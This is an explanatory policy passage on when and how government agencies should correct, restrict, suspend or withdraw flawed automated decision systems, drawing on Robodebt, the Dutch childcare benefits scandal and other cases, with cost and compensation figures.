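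The most obvious cost of a late audit comes from the contract. An agency that leaves early can end up paying for both a service it no longer uses and its replacement. It may also need the old vendor's help to move its data. Under the US government's standard AI clause, even a contractor that has failed pays only a limited share of the cost of shutting a system down.

Lost staff are harder to replace than software. Experienced caseworkers who leave after an agency adopts a system take their knowledge of unusual cases with them, and their replacements need months of training. Tom O'Saben of the National Association of Tax Professionals, quoted by Accounting Today, said the IRS was using AI "so that they can avoid the personnel, which they don't have". If he is right and an auditor finds that a model selects returns badly, the IRS will have nobody to select them by hand.

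The agency may have removed other alternatives. Once it has closed a telephone line and withdrawn the paper form, switching off the chatbot leaves some people with no way to ask a question. The agency probably expected each closure to save money.

Concern for reputation can also discourage audits. An official who promised savings to a minister doesn't want to announce two years later that there were none. It is safer not to check, as when the IRS made its chat service permanent without assessing whether it worked. Agencies under criticism also tend to defend themselves with the results they are proudest of. In November 2026, reports compared Australian tax office letters about unpaid workplace pension contributions with the Robodebt scheme. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) says the office responded by revealing that it had collected A$2.2 billion in such liabilities.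 That total doesn't show how many of the letters were correct.

Officials may also argue, often with good reason, that the old process was worse. If caseworkers used to get 9 per cent of decisions wrong and the system gets 6 per cent wrong, going back would harm 300 more people in every 10,000. But the agency can make this argument only if it measured the old error rate before it retired the old process, and many agencies didn't. The comparison also leaves out the option of repairing the new system. And the errors may differ in kind, since a caseworker's typical mistake might delay a payment by a week while the system's might start a fraud case.

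Officials should separate money they have already spent from money they would still have to spend. If an agency has paid $5 million for a system, and can either repair it for $4 million or replace it for $3 million with something equally good, it should replace the system, because the $5 million is gone in both cases. But the agency hasn't yet paid to retrain staff or move data, so it can still avoid those costs.

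### Correct, restrict, suspend or withdraw

To correct a system, the agency must find out what causes the fault and then check that the repair worked. It needs to test a fresh random sample, not just the cases that exposed the fault, and run its usual test cases to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. New York's MyCity chatbot stayed unreliable despite repeated corrections.

To restrict a system, an agency needs evidence that the errors are concentrated in cases it can recognise in advance. If the fault affects only handwritten forms, the agency can send those 1,500 claims a month to staff and keep the system for the other 8,500. That wouldn't work if the errors affected people whose employers had misreported their wages, because nobody can identify those people when their claims arrive.

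An agency can also restrict the system, for example by letting it flag a claim but not send a letter. Michigan did this in 2015, when it stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. But adding a human reviewer is a weak restriction by itself, since Michigan's investigators had missed many of the system's errors.

Suspending a system should require less evidence. The agency needs to know only that there are credible signs of serious harm and that the harm is continuing, even if it can't yet identify the cause or the exact error rate. In the earlier example, every month spent on a better diagnosis adds 200 wrong decisions. US and EU rules require agencies to stop using some systems in certain circumstances, but an agency can also suspend a system when no rule requires it. It needs to know what will happen to new claims during the suspension.

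A suspension can be narrow. In the Australian pension case, Tse reports that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed a pause on the "nudge" letters. Holding back a letter is much easier than withdrawing a debt, and a pause gives officials time to find out whether the letters were wrong and whether AI was involved. The comparison with Robodebt doesn't establish either.

Withdrawing a system needs the most evidence because it is the hardest step to reverse. The agency should be able to show that no affordable repair would make the system good enough, that another method would do better, or that the system has no lawful basis. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it had evidence that affordable repairs would not be enough, because the system had failed its live pilot even after developers reworked it.

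### How systems come to an end

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) uses timelines of events to examine 40 cases in which organisations abandoned algorithms, and finds that most did so only after deployment. The process had six phases, which could repeat. In the first, discovery, criticism began and the public, affected communities or their advocates called for an end to the system. In the second, diagnosis, they gathered further evidence. In the last, "death", the owner moved away from the system and people sought justice for past harm. Many abandoned systems were still affecting people's lives at that point.

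Outsiders did much of the early work with little access to the evidence, so a process that depends on them will usually be slow. The 40 cases can't show how often agencies drop systems for other reasons, because when an agency cancels a system quietly, there is no public campaign to study. The paper also counts a product as abandoned if at least one user gave it up, so others may still be using it.

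Agencies do sometimes stop using AI systems quietly. The IRS inventory in June 2025 listed nine AI uses as permanently retired and 14 as paused, and GAO thought the real numbers might be higher because of that year's cuts. An agency short of staff or money may drop a good system as readily as a bad one.

Rotterdam stopped using its system after a critical report from its own audit office, and Amsterdam stopped after its pilot. New York's chatbot stayed in use after press investigations and a critical audit, and was shut down only under a new mayor, who had no need to defend it. Evidence mattered in all three cases, but it probably helped that the person deciding had little to lose by stopping.

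### Reopening past decisions

Withdrawing a system does not help the people it has already harmed. To help them, an agency needs a list of the cases the fault could have affected, the original information in each case, a rule for what counts as a wrong decision, and current addresses. It should also stop collecting disputed debts while it checks the cases, starting with those of people who are still losing money.

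An agency doesn't always have to review each case. If a claimant has $30 at stake and a review costs $40, deciding in the claimant's favour is cheaper. The agency can also reverse a whole category of decisions when the reason for them was invalid, as Michigan did with fraud findings that rested only on a claimant's failure to reply. Some dishonest people benefit, but the others get their money back much faster.

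#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by spreading people's recorded income evenly over time. The method was unlawful, and hundreds of thousands of people wrongly received demands for money. Anyone with irregular earnings could see that the averages were wrong, so finding the fault didn't require a large sample of cases. Yet the first class action began only in November 2019, according to a timeline in The Conversation.

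A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected and to pay another A$112 million. The A$112 million covered only interest, and about half of the victims would have received less than A$100 each from it, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). It did not compensate victims for the stress or for what they had gone without while they paid.

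In 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported on Robodebt and called it "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms", as quoted by Australia's Attorney-General, Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The inquiry had uncovered information that the first settlement didn't take into account, and in 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. If an agency settles before anyone has established what its officials knew, it may have to pay more compensation later.

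SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The parts seem to be these:

| Item | Amount (A$) |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or cancelled | 1,760 million |
| First settlement | 112 million |
| Second settlement | 475 million |
| Legal costs and administration of the second settlement | Up to 73.5 million |
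| Total | About 2,420 million |

The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* gives the largest figure, which it describes as forgiven debts. That figure must already include the A$751 million in repayments, or the total would be over A$3 billion. So about A$1 billion of the "cost" is money the government demanded but never received, and had no right to. The true extra expense is the interest, compensation and legal work, plus the cost of running the scheme and the inquiry.

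About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, which works out to A$3,800 each on average. Running the settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 per person registered. The Nightly reported that about 450,000 people were part of the class action, so well over half may get nothing from it. Some may not have been eligible, but others probably missed the notice, had moved, or didn't want to deal with the government again.

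According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often in full and over small mistakes. A risk model helped choose which applications staff checked, but the harsh demands came from officials and the rules they applied. The cost of putting things right therefore reflects the whole process, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the model.

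In this case, officials inside the government had warned about the problem early. One of them was Sandra Palmen, then a government lawyer and now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation. Their warnings didn't stop the demands. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026 that the budget for the operation was approaching €12 billion, though the government hadn't spent all of it. About 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them.

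That is roughly €270,000 for each recognised parent. Parents receive less than that on average, because the operation has other costs, including assessing some 26,000 people whom the government hasn't recognised as victims. The figure is useful mainly as a warning about how expensive it is to rebuild thousands of individual histories years later.

The government had finished nearly all the full assessments by the start of 2026, according to the official progress letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It has since been handling additional compensation, which parents can seek in two ways. They can list their losses on a government website and expect an offer in about a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which then sets an amount. The SGH route takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's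 *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose it.

The ministry was disappointed that more parents didn't take the faster route. But people whom the government falsely accused may understandably prefer to explain themselves to someone outside it. An agency that plans a remedy around an online form should expect many people to want to talk to someone.

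In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every offer by the end of 2027. That target means completing about 10,000 claims in 15 months, which at 300 a month would take until the middle of 2029. The government also has thousands of formal objections to settle, and support from local councils will continue until 2030.

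Records that surface late can still change the outcome. The finance ministry had a "data vault" of sensitive documents and personal data that it hadn't shared with a parliamentary inquiry, and an independent investigation is now under way. Palmen told NPO Radio 1 that she wanted parents to be informed if any of the data was relevant to them.

The group with a claim can also grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government in December about a ruling published on 25 November, in which the court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of an affected parent. Some children had been taken into care after the wrongful demands on their parents. A government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) describes progress on measures for them.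 Compensation cannot give families those years back, so it would have been best to act on the early warnings.

### Keeping a way back

An agency can make it easier to change course by planning for that before launch, for example by running a pilot with a stopping rule, a result agreed in advance that ends the pilot or sends the system back for repair. Suppose experts review 400 pilot decisions, and the agency will stop if 16 or more are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 2 per cent would fail this test less than 1 per cent of the time, and one with an error rate of 6 per cent would fail about 97 per cent of the time.

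A smaller pilot is much less reliable. With 100 decisions and a limit of four errors, the agency would stop the better system about 14 per cent of the time and let the worse one through just as often. The rule also has to name the person who will stop the pilot, because otherwise a bad result may only lead to an extension.

A sunset clause gives the system an end date unless someone renews its approval. The agency then has to show that the system should continue, instead of critics having to show that it should stop. Renewal can easily become a formality, especially if there is nothing to replace the system, so the agency should do the review well before the contract ends. If buying a replacement takes nine months, a review one month before expiry leaves the agency no real choice.

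Keeping some manual capacity helps with this. An agency could have staff decide a random 5 per cent of cases without the system, or 500 a month in the earlier example. If each costs $25 more than an automated decision, the agency would spend an extra $12,500 a month. It would keep people who know how to do the work and, if experts check samples from both, get a fair comparison with the system. If the system were suspended, those staff couldn't immediately take on all 10,000 cases, but they could handle the most urgent claims and train others.

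Expanding a system in stages limits how many people a fault can affect. If the system handles 500 cases a month at first, a 2 per cent error rate produces 20 wrong decisions in two months, compared with 400 at full scale. But a small first stage may miss faults that affect rare kinds of claim or appear only at busy times of year, and the first office to volunteer may have unusually keen staff. Each stage should therefore add different kinds of cases as well as more of them. Use can also grow faster than the checks on it. Sessions with the IRS's voice bots and chatbots grew nearly fivefold between the 2024 and 2025 filing seasons, according to GAO.

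### When waiting does harm

Delay hurts people too, which is the best objection to these precautions. Suppose the new system decides claims in 10 days and the old process takes 40. If the agency holds the system back for two months of testing, 20,000 people wait an extra 30 days for their money. If one in 20 of them falls behind on rent because of the wait, that is 1,000 people, more than the 400 who would have had a wrong decision from a faulty system. Whether the delay is justified depends on how bad each outcome is, so an agency can't judge it by counting only the errors.

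The objection is weaker for fraud detection, where a delay mostly costs the government money and honest claimants lose nothing. The government can estimate its loss from what the old method recovers.

For benefits, the agency can often avoid the choice by letting the system approve claims but not refuse them. If 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims are clear approvals, those claimants can have their money in 10 days while staff decide the other 3,000 and experts test the system's proposed refusals. Some approvals will be wrong. The agency should decide before launch whether it will ask for that money back, and tell claimants what it decided, so that nobody gets an unexpected bill for the agency's mistake.
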